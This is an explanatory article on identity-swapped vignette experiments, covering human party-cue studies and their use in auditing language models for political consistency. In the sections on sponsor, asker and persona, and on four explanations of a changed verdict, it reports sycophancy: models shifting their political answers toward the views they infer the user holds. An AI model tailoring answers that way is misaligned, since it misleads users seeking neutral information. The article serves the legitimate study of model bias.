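# Identity-Swapped Vignettes as Tests of Consistency in Language Model Judgments

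## The test and its basic terms

In a sponsor-swap test, researchers present an evaluator with the same policy attributed to different sponsors and check whether the verdict changes. The evaluator may be a person or a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Political scientists developed the design to study how party names affect public opinion, and researchers now also use it to audit language models.

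An invented bill on emergency powers shows the parts. The evaluator reads:

> A Democratic state senator has introduced a bill that would let the governor suspend a state agency's rules for 90 days in an emergency. How strongly do you support the bill, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)?

A second version replaces "Democratic" with "Republican". A third opens with "The state senate is considering a bill on emergency powers" and mentions no sponsor. The powers, the 90 days and the question are the same in all three.

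Each version is a vignette, a short written scenario for the respondent to judge. *Understanding the Decision-Making Process Between Presenteeism and Absenteeism*, a study of why employees go to work ill, quotes a definition in which a vignette represents "a systematic combination of characteristics". This means the designer decides beforehand which details vary and which stay the same. Here the only detail that varies is the party cue, a statement of which party or politician supports or opposes the policy. The version without this cue is the blind condition. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of language models as sources of political information, uses a weaker form of blinding. It replaces party names with labels such as "Party A", which hides the party's identity but still reveals that a party is involved.

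### What the test measures

Let Y(p, s) stand for the verdict on policy p when the text names sponsor s. The test seeks the difference

Y(p, A) − Y(p, B),

that is, the verdict on a policy under sponsor A minus the verdict on the same policy under sponsor B. If an evaluator gives the governor bill a 5 under the Democrat and a 3 under the Republican, the difference is +2. One bill proves little, so auditors run many and average the differences. That average is the signed gap, and its sign shows which sponsor does better. The flip rate is the share of vignettes on which the verdict changes after the edit, in either direction. On a seven-point scale someone has to decide what counts as a changed verdict; crossing the midpoint, from support to opposition or back, is a natural choice.

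The blind condition splits the difference into two parts. Writing Y(p, 0) for the verdict without a sponsor,

Y(p, A) − Y(p, B) = [Y(p, A) − Y(p, 0)] − [Y(p, B) − Y(p, 0)].

If the blind version of the governor bill scores 5, the Democrat's name had no effect and the Republican's name lowered the score by two points. If the blind version scores 3, the Republican's name had no effect and the Democrat's name raised the score by two points. You can't tell which of these happened by comparing only the two named versions.

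Comparing two names directly can also miss an effect that they share. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) had a language model, playing a range of citizens, judge 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, with no author and then under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 to +1, the names of Pedro Sánchez (centre-left) and Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) each lowered support by 0.10, and that of Santiago Abascal (radical right) lowered it by 0.19. Comparing Sánchez directly with Feijóo would have given an average difference of about zero and missed that both names lowered support.

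A person who has just rated the Democratic version of the governor bill will recognise the Republican one, so survey researchers usually show each respondent a single version, chosen at random, and compare group averages. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, EGAP's methods guide for political scientists, points out that such experiments generally describe groups and not particular individuals. A model that starts a fresh session with no stored memory cannot recall the version it rated before, so an auditor can give one model every version of a bill and subtract one rating from another.

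One advantage of the human design is that respondents have parties. The EGAP guide describes a 2012 experiment by Stephen Nicholson that asked Americans about an immigration reform "backed by Barack Obama", "backed by John McCain" or with no named backer. Among Democrats, the shift from the blind version to the Obama version measures the effect of backing by their own party's candidate, and the shift to the McCain version measures the effect of backing by the other party's. The two effects can differ considerably. *Testing the relationship between political cueing and environmental opinion*, a survey experiment similar in form to the governor vignette, randomly assigned the party of the legislators sponsoring new environmental spending and surveyed a convenience sample of 800 Democrats and Republicans. Republican support was about 12% lower under Democratic sponsors than under Republican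 or bipartisan ones, while Democratic support did not change. A language model belongs to no party, so although its signed gap has a direction, the gap alone cannot show whether the model is favouring its own side, or whether it has one.

### Sponsor, asker and persona

The word "Republican" can apply to three different roles in a prompt. In the governor vignette it describes the sponsor, whose proposal the evaluator judges. It can also describe the asker, who poses the question, as in "I'm a Republican. What do you think of this bill?" Or it can describe a persona, a character the respondent has to adopt, as in "Answer as a Republican voter from Ohio would."

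Confusing the sponsor with the asker can produce a large error. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) changed only the politics of the person asking the questions. When that person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of survey items on which six leading models answered more like Democrats than like Republicans fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. The experiment involved no sponsor, but an auditor who changes the sponsor and also lets the apparent asker change could easily attribute such a shift to the sponsor.

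A persona changes the evaluator. In the experiment by Yeste and colleagues, a single model judged identical posts under different personas. Left-wing personas penalised Sánchez least and right-wing personas penalised him most. This result is evidence of how the model portrays Spanish voters, but little evidence of how it would judge a post without a persona. A sponsor-swap test changes only the sponsor, so simulations that use personas to stand in for human voters do not count as one.

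### Inconsistency, bias and leaning

The term "political bias" is often used for three different properties of an evaluator. An evaluator is inconsistent if its verdict on a policy changes when the policy's sponsor changes. It is biased if that change happens for a bad reason. Its political leaning is its tendency to favour certain policies, whoever proposes them.

An evaluator can show leaning without any inconsistency, or the reverse. The table gives invented scores for three evaluators on the governor bill and on two bills that are more obviously partisan. Each pair lists the score under a Democratic sponsor, then under a Republican one. Scores above 4 count as support and scores below 4 as opposition.

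| Evaluator | Minimum-wage rise | Income-tax cut | Governor bill | Signed gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning and consistent | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Centrist, favours Democratic sponsors | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | +2 | 100% |
| Centrist, moves in both directions | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 0 | 67% |

A conservative would dislike most of the left-leaning evaluator's verdicts, but changing the sponsor alters none of them. The evaluator that favours Democratic sponsors averages exactly 4 on every bill, so a questionnaire that left out the sponsors could well place it at the political centre, yet swapping the sponsor reverses all three of its verdicts. The last evaluator has a signed gap of zero only because two opposite changes in its ratings cancel out. This pattern may be chance, or it may reflect a preference for sponsors who propose what their party usually proposes,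 but neither possibility would be visible from the signed gap alone.

A model's measured political leaning can vary with the instrument used. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine leading models the official texts of Swiss popular votes and compared the results with those from Smartvote, a voting-advice questionnaire with more abstract questions. As its title indicates, the models look progressive on one instrument and centrist on the other. Neither result would show whether a sponsor's name can change the models' answers.

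Showing that an evaluator is biased is harder than showing that it is inconsistent. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defines partisan bias as judging otherwise identical information more favourably when it suits one's political beliefs or allegiances. The definition is meant for experiments such as Geoffrey Cohen's (2003), which attributed the same welfare policy to either party. The reasoning rests on a principle of invariance from rational choice theory, which holds that a judgment should not change when the presentation changes in a way irrelevant to the decision. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding which changes are irrelevant. A reader who learns that a Republican wrote the governor bill may form a view about which agencies' rules would go first, or about whether the author trusts the sitting governor. If those guesses are sound, they are legitimate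 reasons to judge the bill differently. Inferring bias from a changed verdict therefore requires information equivalence, the assumption that changing the name changes no other belief about the scenario.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rightly argue that a strong stance does not prove bias, since a person who hates cats is not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. But they then equate bias with inconsistent writing that systematically favours one side. This conflates observing a pattern with diagnosing bias. If judgments systematically shift towards one party's sponsors, an auditor has good reason to suspect bias, but the sponsor's name may have carried information that a careful reader should have used. Where the name does carry such information, an evaluator with a flip rate of zero may be neglecting evidence.

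### Why auditors test models this way

Voters already ask chatbots political questions. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Voters told NPR they had used chatbots to research local races with little news coverage and to make tables comparing candidates for governor. In such material, a party name appears next to nearly every policy.

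Legislatures use the same tools. News From The States reports that chatbots helped to draft or refine bills and talking points during South Dakota's 2026 session. *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter post on AI in government, cites a National Conference of State Legislatures survey in which AI use among legislative staff rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. A staff member who asks for a summary of the governor bill will probably paste it in with the sponsor's name at the top. Models also grade political writing. Phan and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.5, to score other models' answers for slanted framing. If names influence a grader's judgments, they would affect every score it gives.

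Some evidence suggests that chatbots can give poor voting advice. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared several chatbots with established voting-advice tools. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that the top match was either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. The PVV is on the far right and GroenLinks-PvdA on the left, so an average position on a left–right scale might have looked quite moderate. The comparison did not swap any names, so it does not show how much of the failure came from the party labels rather than poor matching of policies.

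OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, implements an executive order requiring language models bought by the US federal government to be free of "harmful ideological biases". The memorandum directs vendors seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. A vendor's model could receive a centrist score on a questionnaire and still behave like the second evaluator in the table.

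### Four explanations of a changed verdict

Suppose a model gives the governor bill a 5 when its sponsor is a Democrat and a 3 when its sponsor is a Republican. An obvious explanation is bias, meaning that the model favours Democratic sponsors for no reason that bears on the bill.

A second possibility is inference, in which the name changes what the model expects the bill to do. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise this objection to the human experiments. They argue that changing the party cue alters more than a respondent's political motivation, so a difference in verdicts cannot by itself establish motivated reasoning. Ditto and colleagues concede that such explanations are very hard to rule out, but consider them less plausible when the versions differ only politically and the question concerns the material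 itself. They therefore accept support for a specific proposal as a measure and exclude general attitudes. By that standard, asking about this bill is better than asking about emergency powers in general. *Of preferences and priors* goes further. In four studies with 4,010 participants, some people judged a piece of research before learning whether its results suited their politics, and their ratings served as a benchmark for those who knew the results from the start. The analysis modelled preferences and prior beliefs separately, since either could change a rating.

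The change might also be noise. Many models choose their words partly at random and can return a 5 and then a 4 for the same text. They may also react to a harmless rewording. A two-point gap therefore means little until the auditor has a paraphrase baseline, which is the change in verdicts when someone rewords the vignette about as much as the identity swap does but keeps its meaning.

Finally, the model may be showing sycophancy, the tendency to adjust its answers to the views it attributes to the user, even if the user hasn't stated them. If a user pastes in a Democratic senator's bill and asks for an opinion, the model may take the choice of bill as a hint that the user is a Democrat and score the bill higher for that reason. The auditor would then record a preference for Democratic sponsors when the model was actually responding to its guess about the user.

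## What party-sponsor experiments have found in people

Dozens and perhaps hundreds of survey experiments show that party cues change what people think of policies, according to *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2021). On average, people move towards the position of the party they prefer and away from the position of the party they dislike. How far they move is much less settled. In a famous 2003 study, the party's name almost completely overrode the policy's content. In a far larger 2011 study, changing the policy moved opinion two to three times as much as reversing the parties did.

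### Cohen's welfare experiments

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported four main experiments on American students. For the first, he recruited 48 liberals and 31 conservatives who had said earlier in the term that they were committed partisans with strong feelings about welfare. They thought they were in a study of memory. Each read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal that Cohen had made up.

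Some students read about a generous plan and others about a stringent one. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years. It also provided full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and two years of college tuition. The stringent plan paid $250 a month, offered only partial medical insurance and permanently ended all aid after a year and a half. No existing American programme was more generous than the first plan or harsher than the second.

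The report also gave the parties' positions. Either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the percentages were the other way round. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), with these average results:

| Plan and backer | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
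| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Across the two plans, liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Whether the plan was generous or stringent made no overall difference to either group.

The signed gap, Democratic backing minus Republican backing, was therefore +2.31 for liberals and −2.80 for conservatives. In a group with equal numbers of each, the two gaps would nearly cancel, averaging about −0.25. Cohen could see the effect because he had sorted his respondents by party beforehand. The same cancellation can mislead an auditor who averages over several language models, if some models favour Democratic sponsors and others favour Republican ones.

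The plan's content had one effect that Cohen had not predicted. Students on both sides rated a plan more highly when it went against the reputation of the party backing it. With Republican backing, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. With Democratic backing, the stringent plan scored 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, although this difference was only marginally significant. Cohen suggests that people may prefer moderates or may trust speakers who argue against their usual position. Under either explanation, the students noticed when their party acted out of character but still followed it.

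A second study, of 54 liberal students, added a condition that mentioned no party. In that condition, the students rated the generous plan 4.75 and the stringent plan 3.31, so they could tell the plans apart and preferred the one that suited their ideology. The stringent plan's rating rose to 5.00 when Democrats supported it, and the generous plan's rating fell to 3.20 when Republicans supported it. Ratings shifted as much among students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare as among the others. Every version with a party cue gave both parties' positions, so, as Cohen acknowledges, it is unclear whether the liberals were following Democrats or reacting against Republicans.

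The cue was also flawed in both studies, because the report quoted politicians whose arguments changed along with their parties' positions. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the arguments. When Democrats backed the plan, a Democrat praised it for helping the poor and a Republican called it too costly. When Republicans backed it, the Democrat dismissed it as "only a band-aid effort" and the Republican said it gave enough coverage without undermining the work ethic.

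Cohen checked this with 29 more liberals, who read the generous plan either without commentary or with figures, but no quotations, showing that Democrats opposed it. Support fell from 5.20 without commentary to 4.07 with the figures. The party's position evidently has an effect without the arguments, though this 1.13-point drop is smaller than the plan's 1.55-point drop in the second study. With about 15 people in each condition, the follow-up is too small to show how much the quotations contributed.

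The cue might also have changed how students used the scale. A liberal who learns that Democrats support $250 a month might assume that Republicans want even less, which would make $250 look generous. In the third study, 31 conservatives therefore saw a generous and a stringent plan side by side, with the contrast slightly reduced to keep the report believable. Those who saw no party cues preferred the stringent plan, by 4.71 to 3.00. Those told that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the stringent one preferred the generous plan, by 5.00 to 3.57. The students who saw cues reported reading just as carefully as those who didn't, and remembered about as many details. A modest loss of attention could go undetected in a sample this small, but nothing suggests that they stopped reading once they saw the party's name.

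In the fourth study, Cohen examined the process by which the cue changes the verdict. Cohen gave 49 liberal students a report on a job-training programme for people on welfare. Average support was 4.97 without a cue and 3.67 when the report included a statement that Democrats opposed the programme. The students also wrote an editorial that they believed would go to a campus policy institute. Without the cue, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, and with it, 71% wrote against.

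In their editorials, 54% of the students who had read of Democratic opposition described the programme as mostly harsh, for example saying it would "dump beneficiaries into menial labor", compared with 16% of the other students. Students who saw the cue also rated the programme as more conservative and put less weight on personal responsibility. When Cohen controlled for the programme's perceived ideology, the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts, and the weight put on personal responsibility, the effect of the cue disappeared.

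That analysis does not prove that the changed beliefs caused the changed verdicts, because Cohen measured the beliefs but did not vary them separately. A student might have opposed the programme out of loyalty and then looked for faults in it. The fourth study does show that information equivalence failed. The cue changed what students thought the programme would do, so their lower ratings cannot be attributed to loyalty alone.

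The students did not think the cue had affected them. In the fourth study, they rated the influence of the programme's details on their opinion at 5.58 out of 7 and that of party lawmakers at 3.43. Students who had seen the lawmakers' position did not rate its influence significantly higher than those who had not. They rated the lawmakers' influence on other people higher, at 5.24 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 for the average Republican. Asking people whether party names sway them would have missed nearly the whole effect.

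### When the policy outweighs the party

Eight years later the political scientist John Bullock ran two much larger experiments, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults. The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011) includes the news articles they read. In the first experiment, the article described a Wisconsin bill that either expanded or cut coverage under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In one version, 80 of 89 House Democrats voted for the bill and 62 of 69 House Republicans voted against it. Another version swapped the parties, and a blind version left them out.

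Bullock also avoided the problem with Cohen's quotations by keeping each side's arguments the same regardless of party. Opponents of the expansion complained about its cost, and supporters spoke of protecting the vulnerable. One opponent's words stayed the same while the label after his name changed from "R-Milwaukee" to "D-Milwaukee".

The blind version needed more editing. A committee member with no party would have looked odd, so Bullock made this opponent the head of a nonprofit lobbying group. As a result, the two versions with parties match each other more closely than either matches the blind one. An auditor who removes a sponsor from a vignette will often face the same difficulty.

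To compare experiments that use different scales, Bullock expresses each shift as a percentage of the scale's full range. If opinion moves by d points on a scale with k points, the shift is

100 × d / (k − 1) %.

Switching the policy from expansion to cuts moved attitudes by 21–28% of the scale, while reversing the party cues moved them by 9–11%. On Cohen's seven-point scale, these shifts would be 1.3 to 1.7 points for the policy and 0.5 to 0.7 for the parties.

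Cohen's and Bullock's estimates of the effect of policy are closer than their conclusions suggest. Without party cues, liberals in Cohen's study rated his two plans 1.44 points apart, or 24% of the scale, which is within Bullock's range. Their cues were also similar in strength. Bullock told respondents that about 90% of one party and 10% of the other supported the bill, and Cohen's figures were 95% and 10%. When readers had both policy details and party cues, Cohen's students let the party override the plan, while Bullock's respondents still responded to the policy.

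Bullock's appendix also collects earlier experiments that varied a party cue along with something else. Three of them help explain the disagreement. Berinsky (2009) asked about military intervention in South Korea. Arceneaux (2008) and Riggle and colleagues (1992) asked about candidates and changed either the candidate's party or positions.

| Experiment | Respondents | Amount of policy text | Shift from policy content | Shift from party cue |
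|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 28 to 79 students per study | 1–2 paragraphs out of 4–11 | 15–21% | 25–43% |
| Bullock | 2,473 and 3,713 adults | 10 paragraphs out of 16 | 21–28% | 9–11% |
| Berinsky | 4,019 adults | 1–3 sentences | 5–12% | 12–22% |
| Arceneaux | 1,126 adults | 2–3 sentences | 4% or 28%, by issue | 17% or 27%, by issue |
| Riggle, one candidate | Students | One line on each of six policies | 23% | 3% |
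| Riggle, two candidates | Students | One line on each of six policies | 1–2% | 10% |

Cohen used small samples of people who were strongly attached to a party. The general public includes many people with weak attachments or none, who have less reason to follow a party's lead. Small experiments also produce erratic estimates, and with 28 respondents only a large effect can reach statistical significance. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because Berinsky surveyed more than 4,000 adults and still found that the parties mattered more than the facts about the intervention.

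Berinsky's and Cohen's experiments both described the policy briefly. Bullock gave his readers ten paragraphs on who would gain or lose coverage, so they had plenty to judge apart from the vote count. But the table includes an exception to this explanation. The students in the experiment by Riggle and colleagues had a single line on each policy, yet the voting record mattered far more than the party when they read about one candidate. The party mattered more when they compared two candidates.

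The result also depends on how far apart the policies are. Cohen made his contrast extreme, which should have favoured content, and he argues that this makes the larger effect of party more impressive. He also concedes that liberals might have rejected a plan to abolish all aid even if Democrats had supported it. Pairing a large change in policy with a faint party cue, or a trivial change with a prominent cue, could produce almost any ranking of party and policy. Whether party outweighs policy therefore depends on the particular pair of vignettes, and neither Cohen's percentages nor Bullock's describe a fixed trait of voters.

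### Policy information and careful thinking

Chong and Mullinix (2019), in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, found that party cues had less influence on opinions about a policy whose ideological character was obvious than about one whose character was ambiguous. Their summary for LSE (2019) gives the example of choosing between a sales tax and an income tax. Democrats were willing to follow their party to either side, but the party had less influence once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people.

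The earlier example of a bill on a governor's emergency powers is ambiguous in this way because it isn't clearly associated with either party and its description is only one sentence long. People would probably react more strongly to the sponsor's name on that bill than on one raising the minimum wage, so a test that used only the governor bill would overstate how much the sponsor's name affects their judgments in general.

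People also seem less swayed by party cues on issues they consider important. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, based on two surveys of the same people, reports this pattern and finds it strongest when the cue went against the party's usual ideology. Cohen's results don't fit this finding well. He chose students with strong feelings about welfare, yet they followed their parties to positions that defied party tradition. This may be because the welfare plans were made up, so the students could not already have had opinions on them.

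An old theory holds that party cues are heuristics, mental shortcuts for people who lack either the facts or the will to think a policy through. If so, more information and more thought should each weaken the cues' influence. Ordinary surveys can't easily separate the two, because people who enjoy thinking about politics also tend to know more about it. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments to test them separately. They found that policy information weakened the influence of party cues but effortful thinking alone did not.

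This fits Cohen's finding that students who saw a cue read the report as carefully as those who did not. It also gives a likely reason why Bullock's ten paragraphs had so much influence relative to party cues. But weaker cue effects do not show that people have started to judge policies on their merits. According to *Policy over party*, the NOMIS Foundation's summary of the work, some people may search the details for new hints about what their own group would support. For example, a Democrat who learns that a tax falls mainly on the poor can use that fact to guess what other Democrats would think of it.

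Anyone building a sponsor-swap test should therefore choose the length of the policy description deliberately. One-sentence vignettes measure how respondents behave when they have almost no information besides a name. A legislative aide who pastes a whole bill into a chatbot gives it far more information, so if models resemble people in this respect, short vignettes will overstate how much names affect the aide's summaries.

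### How long the effect lasts

Nearly all these experiments measure opinions within minutes of showing the cue, often on the same page, so the effect might be a passing response to the last thing the respondent read. Tappin and Hewitt tested this by surveying Americans in January 2021 and again three days later; 773 people completed both surveys. The first survey randomly showed or withheld Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's positions on five issues, including foreign aid and single-payer healthcare. The second asked for opinions without the cue.

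At first the cue moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale towards the respondent's own side. About 48% of the effect remained after three days, although the 95% interval runs from 10% to 84%. The effect lasted at least as well among respondents who had not given an opinion in the first survey and so could not have been repeating an earlier answer from memory.

That half-point isn't directly comparable with Bullock's 9–11%, because it is the difference between a cue and no cue, whereas Bullock's figure comes from reversing the parties. If own-party support raised opinion by half a point and own-party opposition lowered it by as much, a reversal would shift opinion by a full point, or 17% of the scale. Tappin and Hewitt's average is also likely to be higher than the average for randomly chosen issues, because they needed an effect large enough to track and so chose issues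 on which earlier work had found at least moderate effects.

Other evidence on timing is mixed. Tappin and Hewitt describe Alexander Coppock's replication of Stephen Nicholson's experiment with Obama and John McCain, in which a much smaller initial effect had vanished after ten days. Druckman and colleagues (2010), included in Bullock's appendix, found the opposite pattern. A bipartisan endorsement of a candidate had no immediate effect on how people intended to vote, but an effect of 12–16% two weeks later. These studies used different cues and questions, so they can't be combined to estimate a rate of decay.

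Outside the laboratory, party cues are only one of the many things people hear. *Do voters follow?* used four waves of a Norwegian survey to track opinion before, during and after a 2014 government proposal to ban street begging. Party cues had modest effects as the proposal became prominent. When one party changed its position, its voters did not automatically follow, and opinion among different groups tended to move in parallel. Such a study cannot isolate the effect of a cue as cleanly as a randomized experiment can, but its results are a reason to doubt that Cohen's two-point shifts occur routinely in politics.

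Experimenters are also limited in what they can swap when politicians have already taken positions on a real policy. Tappin and Hewitt used positions that Trump and Obama had taken, so they could show or hide the names but not exchange them. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does party trump ideology*, made use of the fact that Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements.

### Learning from the other party

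In Cohen's studies and in Tappin and Hewitt's, the two parties always took opposite sides. Respondents who moved towards their own party also moved away from the other, so the data cannot show which party influenced them. An experimenter has to vary each party's position independently to separate the two influences.

The political scientists Anthony Fowler and William Howell ran party-sponsor experiments on the federal minimum wage and concluded that people update their views in response to leaders of both parties. Hertz (2021), in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?*, repeated the design with 1,210 Democrats and Republicans. In the experiment, Nancy Pelosi, then the leading Democrat in the House, supported one of three wage levels, and Mitch McConnell, the leading Republican in the Senate, supported one of another three, giving nine combinations. Respondents then named the wage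 they preferred.

In simplified form, the analysis fits the equation

W = a + b × (own leader's wage) + c × (other leader's wage) + d × (respondent's party),

where W is the wage that a respondent prefers. If people simply rejected whatever the other side proposed, c would be negative. Hertz found that b and c were both 0.22. A leader who asked for one dollar more raised the preferred wage by about 22 cents, whichever party the leader came from. Republicans on their own moved by 29 cents for each of Pelosi's dollars, and McConnell's position had no statistically significant effect on them.

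One alternative explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen, whoever mentioned it. A respondent with no firm view on wages who has just seen $15 may give an answer near $15. Showing the same figures without attributing them to anyone would help distinguish anchoring from learning.

Hertz at first found no significant results on two other issues, national security spending and a hypothetical infrastructure bill. After Hertz removed extreme answers, such as infrastructure bills of more than $6 trillion, both leaders' positions affected preferences on infrastructure, but only the position of the respondent's own leader affected preferences on national security. Because Hertz removed these answers after the first analysis had found nothing significant, these results deserve less confidence than the one on wages. They still suggest that people's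 reactions to the opposing party depend on the issue.

### Whether liberals and conservatives react alike

Single experiments can support either the view that party sponsorship sways both sides about equally or the view that it sways one side more. Cohen's liberals shifted by 2.31 points and his conservatives by 2.80, which looks roughly symmetrical. But in the experiment on environmental spending described earlier, only Republicans changed their answers when the sponsor changed.

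The meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, which statistically combined many earlier studies, found that liberals and conservatives were about equally receptive to party cues. Critics objected that researchers had picked the issues in those studies for convenience or interest, and that the issues did not represent the range of questions on which parties disagree. If liberals happened to be unusually easy to move on the chosen issues, for instance, the pooled result could look symmetrical when the usual pattern was not.

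*American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* addresses this objection in four experiments, each with more than 1,200 participants, and measures ideology in four ways. The first two experiments used samples matched to the American population by quotas and found similar responses from liberals and conservatives. The third used a convenience sample and found that conservatives were significantly more likely to follow their party. The fourth used a representative sample and found similar responses on every measure except right-wing authoritarianism, a questionnaire scale that covers deference to authority and attachment to convention.

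On balance, the evidence favours rough symmetry between liberals and conservatives in the United States. The third experiment was an exception, and a researcher who had run only that one would have reported a clear difference between the two groups. The sample of people, like the sample of issues, can distort a comparison.

### Why one issue is never enough

Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, measured how much of the disagreement between experiments might come from their choice of issues. He reanalyzed earlier data and ran a new experiment on 34 current American policy issues. Effects plausibly varied one-third to two-thirds as much between issues as between published studies. Researchers who used the same method on similar people could therefore find quite different effects by asking about different policies.

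Guisinger and Saunders (2016) similarly argue that experiments on a single foreign policy issue hide systematic differences in the effect of leaders' cues, and that these differences depend on how opinion is distributed before the cue. If nearly everyone already agrees with a policy, an endorsement can persuade few additional people.

Some simple statistics show why more respondents cannot fix this. Suppose that the true effect of a sponsor's name varies from issue to issue, with a standard deviation of ω. An auditor picks J issues at random and measures the effect n times on each, with random error of standard deviation σ in each measurement. The standard error of the overall average is then

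√(ω²/J + σ²/(Jn)).

Increasing n, the number of measurements per issue, shrinks only the second term. With one issue, the uncertainty never falls below ω, however large n is.

Suppose the average effect across all issues is half a point and ω is 0.4 points, both invented figures. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one issue in ten will show no effect or a reversed one, and about one in ten will show an effect of at least a full point. An auditor who tested only one of these issues could measure its effect perfectly and still be badly wrong about the rest. Testing 34 issues reduces the uncertainty from the choice of issues to about 0.07 points.

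This matters particularly for language models, because repeating a question to a model takes much less work than writing a good new vignette. Ten thousand runs of the governor bill would give a very precise estimate of the effect for that bill only. An auditor with a fixed budget will usually learn more from adding policies, and should report both the average effect and how widely it varies among them.

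The effects in the human experiments also vary too much to provide a standard for judging a model. Reversing the parties moved Cohen's students by as much as 43% of the scale and Bullock's adults by about 10%, and other cues had no detectable effect. An auditor deciding how large a test to run should start from the smallest shift that would matter in the model's intended use. For a model that summarises bills for legislators, that shift might be far smaller than the two points by which Cohen's students moved.

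## What a party name implies about the policy

A sponsor's name can change an evaluator's verdict even if the evaluator doesn't care about party at all. Consider an invented bill that creates a childcare programme without mentioning how the state will pay for it. The evaluator thinks a tax rise is 70% likely under sponsor A and 30% likely under sponsor B. On a seven-point scale, it rates the programme 3 with a tax rise and 5 without one, whoever proposes it. Its expected ratings are:

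- sponsor A: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6
- sponsor B: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4

A sponsor-swap test would record a gap of 0.8 points in B's favour. The gap disappears if the text specifies whether the programme will need a tax rise. Both ratings become 3 if it will and 5 if it won't.

An evaluator's inferences about a bill can also hide a preference for the bill's sponsor. Suppose the evaluator adds half a point to anything sponsor A proposes. When the text omits the funding, A's bill scores 4.1 and B's scores 4.4, so an auditor would conclude that the evaluator favours B. When the text states the funding, A's bill scores half a point higher than B's.

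Whether the original gap is reasonable depends on whether the guesses are accurate. If bills like this one had actually led to tax rises 40% of the time under A's party and 30% under B's, a well-informed evaluator would give ratings of 4.2 and 4.4. Only 0.2 points of the gap would be justified, and the other 0.6 would come from an exaggerated picture of A's party. An auditor could fairly call that a bias, although it is a mistaken belief and not a preference.

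### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, state formally the assumption that the childcare example breaks. Let b(p, s) stand for what an evaluator believes about the unstated features of policy p when the text names sponsor s. Information equivalence requires

b(p, A) = b(p, B)

for every evaluator, at least for beliefs that could affect the verdict. Assigning vignettes at random does not guarantee this. Randomization makes the groups of respondents alike on average, but the respondents in one group may still imagine a different bill from those in the other.

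Dafoe and colleagues expect such differences to follow real-world correlations. In their "realistic Bayesian" model, people know roughly which things go together and use each new fact to update their guesses about the rest. A respondent who reads that a country is a democracy will therefore think it more likely to be in Europe, because many democracies are. The model predicts that a vignette experiment will have much the same confounding as a study of real countries, where democracy is also correlated with wealth, trade and geography.

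Some research questions don't require assuming information equivalence. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey 2015), an earlier draft, distinguishes the effect of presenting a label from the effect of believing the fact it describes. An auditor might ask how a chatbot's summary of a bill changes when a legislative aide leaves the sponsor's name on it. That question is about the effect of presenting the name, which includes whatever the chatbot infers from it. The auditor needs the assumption only when attributing the change to a preference between parties.

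### The democracy experiment

In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 3,080 Americans, extending a study by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks on whether the public is less willing to attack democracies. Respondents read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused all requests to stop. The text randomly described the country as a democracy or as not a democracy. Respondents then said whether they would support using military force against it.

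Respondents also answered ten placebo questions about things the experimental change should not affect. These covered the country's region, wealth, religion, race, oil reserves, military spending and various ties to the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to see these features as results of its current form of government.

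In the basic version of the vignette, the two groups gave significantly different answers to all ten questions. Respondents who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country that was allied with the United States. Any of those features might make an American reluctant to attack it. Telling some respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news made little difference to the imbalance.

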